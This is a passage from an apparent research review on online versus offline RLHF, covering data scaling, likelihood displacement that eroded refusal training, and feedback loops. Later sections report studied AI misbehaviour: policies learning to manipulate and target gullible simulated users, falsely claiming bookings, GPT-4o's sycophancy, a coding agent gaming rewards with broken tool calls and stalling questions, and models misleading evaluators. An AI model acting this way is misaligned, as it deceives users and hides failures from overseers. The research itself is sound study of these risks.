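Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that current methods gain little from more preference data. But the plateau in that study came from adding prompts for policy training while the reward model stayed frozen, so the extra prompts brought no new human judgements. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts. The learned reward kept rising, while scores on mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then barely moved.

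In a test with 11,000 mathematics questions, reward models trained on more questions or more solutions were better at picking the best of several answers. New questions helped more than extra solutions to the same ones. This result doesn't support the claim that additional labels are nearly useless, though it may not carry over to preferences because these labels recorded whether solutions were correct.

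Larger policies also gained less from a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward model limit the benefit of further training, a problem new labels might address.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise found that more training data can hurt. Raising the percentage of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, apparently because good prompts were scarce. This result also concerns prompts for the policy, so it does not show how much preference labels add.

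### How long can a team wait between updates?

The periodic version in the Google DeepMind experiment collected 25,600 labels (400 batches of 64) before each refresh. At 20,000 labels it had not yet refreshed, so every label was on a response from the starting model, as in offline RLHF. The headline comparison at 20,000 labels therefore can't show how well iterated RLHF would do with shorter rounds.

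Asghari and colleagues say that shorter intervals work better but take too much computing, because each round retrains both models on all the labels so far. With $k$ equal rounds, training processes $(k+1)/2$ times as many labels as were collected. Eight rounds therefore take about 4.5 times as much computing as one. Retraining after every batch of 64 would take 3,125 rounds and about 1,560 times as much computing, so the online version makes small updates instead.

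Real projects have varied widely in how many labels they collect between updates. The weekly rounds of Bai and colleagues averaged about 4,400 labels, while the batches for Llama 2 averaged more than 70,000. At the rate Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2, 64 labels would arrive about every nine minutes and 25,600 in two and a half days. A large labelling operation could supply an online algorithm with batches of 64, but the developer would have to update the policy and send out new responses every few minutes.

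Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested older responses on a smaller scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with a reward model as the rater. In one version, both responses in each pair came from the current policy, while in the other, one came from the previous round's policy and one from the original model. With the older responses, the final win rate was only slightly lower (91.7% versus 92.5%), but the average reward was much lower (−2.63 versus 0.21). Age was not the only difference between the versions, because a response from the original model is often easy to beat.

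A cleaner experiment would keep the online algorithm unchanged and vary only the delay, by having raters judge responses from the policy of one, ten, 100 or 400 batches earlier. This would show directly how quickly labels become less useful.

### Iterated DPO with the same number of labels

Xiong and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels on a 3-billion-parameter model, using the helpfulness prompts from Anthropic's dataset. A 13-billion-parameter reward model acted as the rater and also scored the results. Offline DPO trained on 77,000 labelled pairs. Iterated DPO started with 25,000 of those and collected 52,000 new labels over three rounds, for the same total.

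They also tested two methods without fresh labels. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) trains a reward model on the fixed pairs, uses it to select from newly generated responses, and runs DPO on the selection. Multi-step RSO does this in stages, so each stage moves the policy only part of the way.

| Method | Fresh labels | Average gold reward | Win rate against offline DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 50% |
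| RSO | None | 2.25 | 54% |
| Multi-step RSO | None | 2.59 | 63% |
| Iterated DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 67% |

Iterated DPO scored 0.52 higher than offline DPO, but multi-step RSO achieved 0.44 of that gain without any new labels. On prompts from another dataset, offline DPO scored 1.71, multi-step RSO 2.41 and iterated DPO 2.46. Most of the improvement in this experiment could therefore come from training on better-chosen responses, with only a small part requiring fresh labels. The difference was larger when GPT-4 compared each method with offline DPO, with iterated DPO scoring 65% and multi-step RSO 57%, but 100 prompts are too few to be sure of an eight-point gap. Iterated DPO and multi-step RSO also select responses differently, so the 0.08 between them in the first comparison is only a rough estimate of what fresh labels added.

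*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from what it calls online RLHF, without collecting new human labels. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of DPO, using 20,000 prompts per round. A reward model that they had trained once on public datasets chose the best and worst response to each prompt. They explain that most open-source projects can't afford human raters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.2% after supervised training, 22.5% after offline DPO and 31.3% after the three rounds. The 8.8-point gain over offline DPO is therefore evidence for on-policy sampling, not for fresh labels.

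Their rounds also took less training time than those of Asghari and colleagues, because each round continued from the last policy instead of starting over. This halved the training time without a visible loss in performance. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from a policy that has already overoptimized can go badly, so the approach probably depends on stopping each round before that happens.

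In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, ordinary online DPO raised the win rate from 78.1% after the first round to 91.2% after the third. Each round also added labels, so the rise reflects both fresher data and more data. The experiment is more useful for judging deliberate exploration, because all the methods had the same number of rounds. XPO, Xie and colleagues' optimistic method, finished at 91.6%. Zhang and colleagues' method, which gives a bonus to pairs that differ in ways past comparisons have rarely covered, finished at 92.8%.

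The differences were larger on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a different judge. Online DPO scored 36.1%, XPO 38.2% and the new method 41.6%. In a separate test on medium-difficulty programming problems, with labels that came from running the code, online DPO raised the share solved from 3.8% to 14.5%, and the new method raised it to 18.8%. Exploration helped in every case, but by much less than in the Google DeepMind experiment, which also changed how the policy and reward model learned.

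Fresh labels from people may be worth less than these simulations suggest. When Ziegler and colleagues used human raters, online collection clearly helped with summaries but not with the style of stories. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers least often on pairs of summaries from the same policy. If agreement is a fair measure of accuracy, a majority vote on those pairs would have needed several times as many labels to be as reliable as one on the easiest pairs. The simulated rater in the Google DeepMind experiment also makes uncertain choices on close pairs, but its errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes, and they don't increase with fatigue.

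## Which safety failures come with a fixed dataset?

Training on a fixed dataset can make a model less safe even when every label is correct, because it also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody judged. Without fresh labels, the developer has to find the problem by examining the data before training or testing the model afterward.

### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO's loss can improve while both responses in a pair become less likely. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one of two refusals, each 40% of the time, and complies the remaining 20% of the time. A rater prefers the first refusal. If training lowers the first refusal to 20% and the second to 2%, the loss improves because the preferred refusal has gone from equally likely to ten times as likely as the other, but the model now complies 78% of the time.

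Song and colleagues proved that DPO's loss permits this kind of leak. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that ordinary training can produce it. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the preferred response's probability. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

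In the simplest experiment, DPO trains a model on a single prompt that asks whether it would make a certain statement, and the model answers in one word. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to other spellings of "no", so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this case. Stopping training early would have left the reversal in place.

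This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector, and training on a pair moves the model's internal state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. Other tokens also gain if their vectors point in the direction of that move. Suppose each vector had one coordinate, for how affirmative the word is, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would move its state one unit in the affirmative direction, changing the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 2, −2 and −3. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. In real training the token vectors also change, which pushes the score of "No" back up, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

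Displacement is therefore worst when the model represents the two responses similarly. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle u_w,u_l\rangle-\|u_w\|^2$$

Here $u_w$ and $u_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict this drop.

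### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse about 370 unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. An AI judge marked refusals as better than other responses, and a reward model chose the better response when both were refusals or neither was. After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held out of training.

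Both models already refused often, so the data paired two refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One of these prompts asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused in both of the paired responses, but it wrote the email after training.

These models trained on their own responses, so unfamiliar text from other models did not cause the drop. The drop may be unusually large, though, because the researchers chose the highest learning rate that kept training stable and used only the refusal pairs as data.

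A frozen reward model could resist this shift if it gave the harmful email a low score, which would penalize the policy for writing it. But displacement can still occur when the policy trains on its own samples, as it does in GRPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that correct answers often gain little probability under GRPO, or even lose some. In models that use search tools, this drop in probability can accelerate until training collapses, according to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025).

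Razin and colleagues propose filtering out pairs with similar responses before training. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, about 18 pairs. Refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked too, but keeping more made refusals drop again. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less.

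Filtering made the preferred refusals less likely and the supervised loss made them more likely, yet filtering produced more refusals. Evidently, a model can become less likely to use the exact wording of a refusal and still refuse in other words. Measuring the probability of the preferred response is therefore a poor substitute for testing what the model does.

Later work has not settled on a fix. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied the CHES filter to general preference data and got a length-adjusted win rate of 6.2% when keeping half the pairs, compared with 8.1% when keeping 90%. It argues for finding better ways to train on difficult pairs instead of discarding them. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the fall in the probability of preferred responses, but it did not test the same method without the term. *Displacement-Resistant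 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for loss functions that avoid displacement by design. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### Whose responses teach safety best?

Many public datasets pair a strong model's response, marked as preferred, with a weaker model's. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety. They ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety prompts for each and varying only the source and labelling of the responses. They then tried to get harmful answers with 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response the worst harm score. The table shows the success rates for four of the models.

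| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the model itself, ranked by a reward model | 10% | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 22% | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 25% | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred, the model's own rejected | 53% | 56% | 52% | 66% |

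The model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly depended on the source of the responses, so a developer who checked only those scores could miss the difference.

A second measure in the same paper counts a response as a successful attack if it contains no standard refusal phrase. By this measure, however, training on responses from the pool of 11 models did better than training on the model's own responses in five cases and tied in the sixth. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the attack success rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own responses. Models trained on their own responses may often have avoided serious harm without plainly refusing.

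Wang and colleagues think that mixed data lets a model learn the wrong distinction. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, the model can lower its loss by imitating GPT-4o's style without learning anything about harm. Consistent with this, training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones almost perfectly.

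But they could not find the telltale feature. Attacks succeeded 51% of the time in a version where the preferred responses came from the original dataset. The success rate was 49% with average lengths matched, 60% with formatting marks removed, and 53% with relevance to the prompt matched.

This seems to conflict with the refusal experiment, in which training on a model's own responses reduced its refusals. A likely explanation is that the responses in a useful pair differ in safety but in little else. Llama's pairs of refusals hardly differed in safety, while pairs of a GPT-4o response and a weaker model's response differed in much besides safety. Razin and colleagues also trained on human-labelled pairs of a refusal and a non-refusal, written by many different models, and saw no loss of refusals. In those pairs, a response's style was less likely to reveal its label.

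Studies of supervised safety training, which imitates good responses without comparing pairs, give more mixed results. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models that harmful prompts were harmful and should be refused. They then trained each model, without that instruction, on those of its own answers that an AI safety filter accepted. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on the benchmark HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%. Training on two datasets derived from larger models gave rates of 24.4% (STAR-1) and 41.2%. But with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on STAR-1 led to fewer harmful responses than training on the model's own answers (21.3% against 27.1%), though it also led the model to refuse more harmless prompts (12% against 1.6%).

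These datasets differ in size and selection as well as authorship. In a fairer test, Lee and colleagues used the same method on two small models of similar size and swapped their data. The DeepSeek model's combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals fell by 14.3 points when it was trained on Qwen's answers, and by only 8.0 points with its own in the main experiment. But Qwen's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on DeepSeek's answers. *STAR-S* (2026) found that safety data from stronger models worked about as well as self-generated data or slightly worse.

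Imitating a safer model can also make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three models on OpenAI o1-mini's responses to 28,000 attack prompts in ten languages. After training, attacks on Gemma-2-2B-IT succeeded 21.6% of the time, up from 5.0%. The rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, and the rise for Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant. About a third of the responses were nuanced answers close to harmful topics, and removing them reduced or reversed the damage. The experiment did not also train the models on their own responses, so it does not show that using another model's responses caused the damage.

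### Labels that no longer fit the model

A label that was right when a rater gave it can become misleading. Raters who judged an older model penalized its mistakes, which a newer model may no longer make, and they never saw the newer model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues' harmlessness labels carried this risk because nearly all of them were for the initial model's responses.

Labels in a fixed dataset can also go out of date when standards change. If a developer decides that its assistant should now answer medical questions it used to deflect, the old labels still favour deflecting. Checking them for accuracy will not help, because the raters followed the instructions they had. *PolicyAlign* (2026) offers one way round this by having a model generate its training signal from a written safety policy, which the developer can revise. On harmless questions that look unsafe, Qwen2.5-7B complied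 94.4% of the time before training, 88.8% after PolicyAlign and 81.6% after ordinary supervised safety training.

The gap may be widest when a chat model starts to use tools. Preferences between pairs of replies give a model little guidance on which files to open or what to do with a password it finds in them. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) tested models connected to external tools against attacks that look like ordinary requests. On a strict measure, no model refused more than 25% of the attacks, although several had received extensive safety training. Refusal rates averaged over repeated attempts were about four times as high as the strict rates.

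We would expect this if judgements about chat transfer poorly to tool use. But the study did not vary the age or content of the labels, and attacks disguised as ordinary requests are hard to refuse in any case. Fresh labels would not close the gap if raters still judged only chat replies. The developer needs prompts and actions from the new setting, whether it collects them once or continuously.

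### The safety case for fixed data

A developer with a fixed dataset can examine all of it before training. In Ziegler and colleagues' online runs, checks on workers could come after the model had already learned from their labels. Experiments show that screening can prevent harm. Removing similar pairs preserved refusals, and removing borderline answers reduced successful attacks. *DOG-DPO* (2026) also selects its safety pairs before training, and uses harmless prompts to test whether the apparent gain comes from refusing everything. Screening can also catch hostile labels if the developer knows what to look for.

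However, reading the data does not always reveal these flaws. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong with Llama's pairs of refusals, and Wang and colleagues checked three plausible features without finding the flaw. The CHES score identified the dangerous pairs because it is computed from the internal state of the model about to be trained. The same pairs could score differently in another model, so a dataset needs to be checked again for each new model.

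Fixed data also lets researchers repeat a result and trace its cause. Zhang and colleagues retrained Gemma on the same data several times and got an average attack success rate of 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the damage was not a chance result. They could then remove the suspect answers and train again. An online project can save its labels and replay them, as Tang and colleagues did with simulated ones. But removing an early label changes the policy, and so changes the responses that raters would have seen afterwards. Finding out what they would have chosen requires new raters and a new run. Keeping dated versions of a dataset should help an auditor later establish what a model learned from, but this argument rests on good engineering practice, not experimental results.

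A fixed dataset also doesn't have to produce a less safe model. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on a fixed set of its own answers and got a combined rate of harmful answers and needless refusals of 29.7%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with continuous sampling. Training on the fixed set took about a seventh of the time. An AI filter judged the answers in both cases, so the experiment tests the effect of using fixed rather than new answers. It doesn't compare old human labels with new ones.

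The claim that offline RLHF protects raters is so far only an argument, since these experiments did not measure whether raters fare worse in online projects. In offline RLHF, raters never see what a policy produces while it searches for higher rewards, and the developer can screen responses before showing them to anyone. Deliberate exploration in online RLHF would expose raters to stranger text than the starting model writes. But making a fixed dataset can also be unpleasant, as when Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers provoked harmful replies on purpose.

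With a fixed dataset, the policy cannot influence its raters during training, because the labels already exist. It can still exploit a frozen reward model, and it can inherit mistakes that an earlier model led raters to make. The protection also lasts for only one round of training. If the developer collects the next dataset from people who use the trained model, its responses can affect their judgements.

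## Can a model influence the live feedback it learns from?

In online RLHF, a policy's replies can change what raters believe, feel or want, and the raters' labels then become part of the reward that trains the policy next. This can happen even if nobody designed the policy to influence people. If flattering replies earn better labels, training reinforces flattery just as it reinforces accuracy.

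A policy can mislead a rater about quality, for example by reporting a booking it never made. It can also please a rater without misleading them, by agreeing with their opinion or praising their poem. Over time, it might change what raters want, so that people who read hundreds of breezy summaries come to find careful ones dull. It can also affect which feedback the developer collects, if users who get a certain kind of reply leave without rating it. More careful checking helps against false claims of success but not against a change in taste, because the rater then reports the new taste accurately. The guarantees for online RLHF don't cover changes in taste, since they assume that earlier responses don't affect later preferences.

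### When an agent can rig its reward

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximize it. Let $h$ be the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and $P(R\mid h)$ the probability that the learning process gives to reward function $R$ after that history. The value of a policy $\pi$ is

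$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R(h)$$

The policy affects the history, and the history determines both how well the agent scores and which reward function does the scoring. A learning process is unriggable if, from any partial history $h_m$, the expected reward function

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable. A stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the environment $\mu$ alone settles the reward function and the agent can only find out about it:

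$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

In their example, a child chooses a career by asking one parent. The banker reward function gives 10 for becoming a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it can pick the reward function by picking the parent, so the process is riggable. With a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, the child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. But asking the father and becoming a banker would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and asking him and becoming a doctor would have scored 1 instead of 0 under the doctor reward function. The child's choice of parent is therefore worse under both of the reward functions it might have learned.

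If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think, asking either one only reveals an opinion they already hold, and the process is uninfluenceable. A process can be unriggable but still open to influence. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns a reward if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can press a switch so that it earns the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected reward function doesn't change. The agent presses the switch anyway, because it can then earn the reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

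Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in expectation, and only if the set of possible environments is large enough. Every unriggable process then has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, but the counterpart may need odd rewards, such as one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling of its reward functions (one that preserves weighted averages) would lead the best policy to accept a guaranteed loss under all of them, as the child did. A riggable process therefore doesn't always cause such a loss with its actual rewards.

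The theory assumes an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and plans for the reward function it will end up with. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", so the agent avoided asking them and went straight for the banker's money. It expected a reward of 4.9 under its unresolved mixture of reward functions, but scored −0.1 under the doctor reward function.

Ordinary RLHF rewards a response for scoring well now, not for making later raters more generous, so it doesn't train a policy to plan ahead like this. But a rater reads a response before judging it, so a policy can learn to mislead or please people without any planning. A policy that deliberately changes their preferences would be more of a concern with training over long conversations or repeated contact.

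Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote down an hour ago, which corresponds to fixed labels, with telling it to maximize the reward that somebody will write down in an hour, which corresponds to live labels. The agent can interfere with what the person writes only in the second case. They propose using the reward that the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. For RLHF, this would mean estimating how people would judge a response if the model's earlier output had not affected them, and labels from people who have never used the model might come close. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, which is also what lets online RLHF correct mistakes.

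### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a policy learns from users it can influence. They ran iterated RLHF with simulated users, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, another language model played the users and rated the latest policy's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the policy on these conversations with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which doesn't need pairs because it learns from single responses marked good or bad.

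In each of the four settings, a reply could earn good feedback without serving the user well.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on acting on it |
| Booking help | A successful booking, although the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
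| Advice on a risky action | Later replies, if the user took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers also varied the share of users who reward bad advice in therapy-style conversations, since it's unrealistic to assume that everyone does. Each user had a short profile, which suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot for these manipulable users and independence for the others. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to answer the rest appropriately. It also learned to do this when the profiles did not say outright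 that a user was gullible. Encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so treating the two groups differently earned the most reward.

Selecting the best-rated conversations may also give a small group of users disproportionate influence. Only the top 6.25% of conversations counted as positive examples, so if manipulable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of conversations could supply up to about a third of those examples.

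Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Even when all users were manipulable, training often didn't affect scores for sycophancy (seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a false belief) or toxicity. When 2% of therapy users were manipulable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Private reasoning wasn't much more revealing. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even though it hadn't been trained with such reasoning.

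The researchers tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety data into each round. This did little, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. In the therapy setting, it lowered scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without making the model less harmful to users, so a developer might wrongly conclude the problem was solved.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming success, but the policy learned to nudge users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. The filter let this milder behaviour through, so it stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy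 still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

Williams and colleagues set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often real users would cause it. They told the simulated users how to react, and the booking tool always failed. Every run also used new feedback each round, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with a frozen reward model fitted to the same users. It also doesn't show lasting changes in what people want. Runs with conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not produce much more harm than runs with one or two turns.

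The targeting result applies more to users than to paid annotators. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception when annotators converse with the model themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because the annotators' messages reveal something about them.

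### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

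Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

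The live test that influenced the decision to release could easily have missed the problem, because its measures included the same thumbs ratings that the update used as a reward. If agreeable replies earn more thumbs-up, training on ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the model then scores better on a test based on ratings.

OpenAI afterwards said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if live tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users opt in to early versions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

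These accounts make it plausible that user ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but they don't establish how much. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no comparison with a model trained without the ratings. It also didn't say which version of the model users had rated, or whether new ratings kept arriving during training. If the ratings were a stored batch, the training itself was offline RLHF, and the model could influence its feedback only from one release to the next.

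It is hard to run a cleaner test of user preferences on stored data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) compared the thumbs-up rate for Claude conversations that might undermine a user's own judgement or control with the overall rate. The ratings covered whole conversations, and how the same person would have rated a different reply was unknown. Such data can show a link between approval and risky conversations, but not that users approved because of the risky part.

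### A coding agent retrained every few hours

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described training its coding agent Composer on users' behaviour. According to the data-science site Daily Dose of DS, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and turns them into rewards, based for example on whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied message. It then updates the model, checks it for regressions, and can release the result as often as every five hours. In live tests, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

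Cursor also disclosed that the agent had learned to exploit its rewards. According to AI Beat (2026), Composer deliberately issued broken tool calls (requests to other software) on hard tasks, because Cursor's training data left out malformed outputs. Suppose a kept edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1, and the agent succeeds on 30% of hard tasks. Attempting an edit then has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call never enters the data and so brings no penalty. Training lowers the probability of the failed edits, and some of that probability can move to broken calls. The developer then no longer learns about the agent's failures on hard tasks, even though the agent hasn't fooled or flattered the user.

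Composer also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary clarifying questions, according to a summary on the developer site daily.dev. A rejected edit counted against the agent, so postponing one was safer. Cursor considers reward hacking an especially serious problem in this kind of training, because the model can exploit any weakness in the production system, including the way data is collected. Cursor's account is better evidence of a feedback loop than OpenAI's, because it describes new versions learning from reactions to the current one. But the rewards came from users' actions rather than from their comparisons of responses.

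### Flattery and persuasion with frozen rewards

Live collection can't be the only cause of these failures, because policies can also learn to flatter people from old labels. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They measured how well each feature predicted which response people preferred. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful responses. Some of this data came from Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds, so live collection may have contributed to the bias towards agreement. But once the dataset was complete, any policy trained on it could pick up the same bias.

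Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction in 95% of cases. A correction that came with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

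Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its comments on a text to whether the user liked it, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses made another model less likely to repeat mistakes or change its answers to suit the user. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contribute too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that such research does not measure how people perceive the behaviour.

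In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether optimizing a fixed reward makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Correctness barely improved in any experiment, but approval rose.

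| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Share of wrong outputs accepted before training | Share accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote. The training used no new human labels. The programming reward used no human labels, although Wen and colleagues designed it to resemble how their evaluators checked code.

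*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) attributes a significant part of these results to major bugs. In the question task, the reward model was not given the passage, so it could reward arguments for being plausible but not for being correct. The policy's passages were cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model and found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other two experiments, and they do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

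This also weakens the case for Williams and colleagues' results, because they cited Wen and colleagues' study as supporting evidence from real people. There is still good evidence that fixed labels and frozen reward models can favour flattery, and weaker evidence that optimizing a fixed reward makes people worse at spotting errors.

Live feedback adds further risks because a policy can learn what works on its current users, including tactics that no earlier model tried. A frozen reward model contains only the weaknesses that raters showed when they gave their labels. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving three groups of policies the same number of labels. The first group would learn from a frozen reward model, the second from fresh labels by people new to the model, and the third from fresh labels by people who kept using it. The difference between the second and third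 groups would show how the model's earlier output affected its raters.

### What fresh labels can correct

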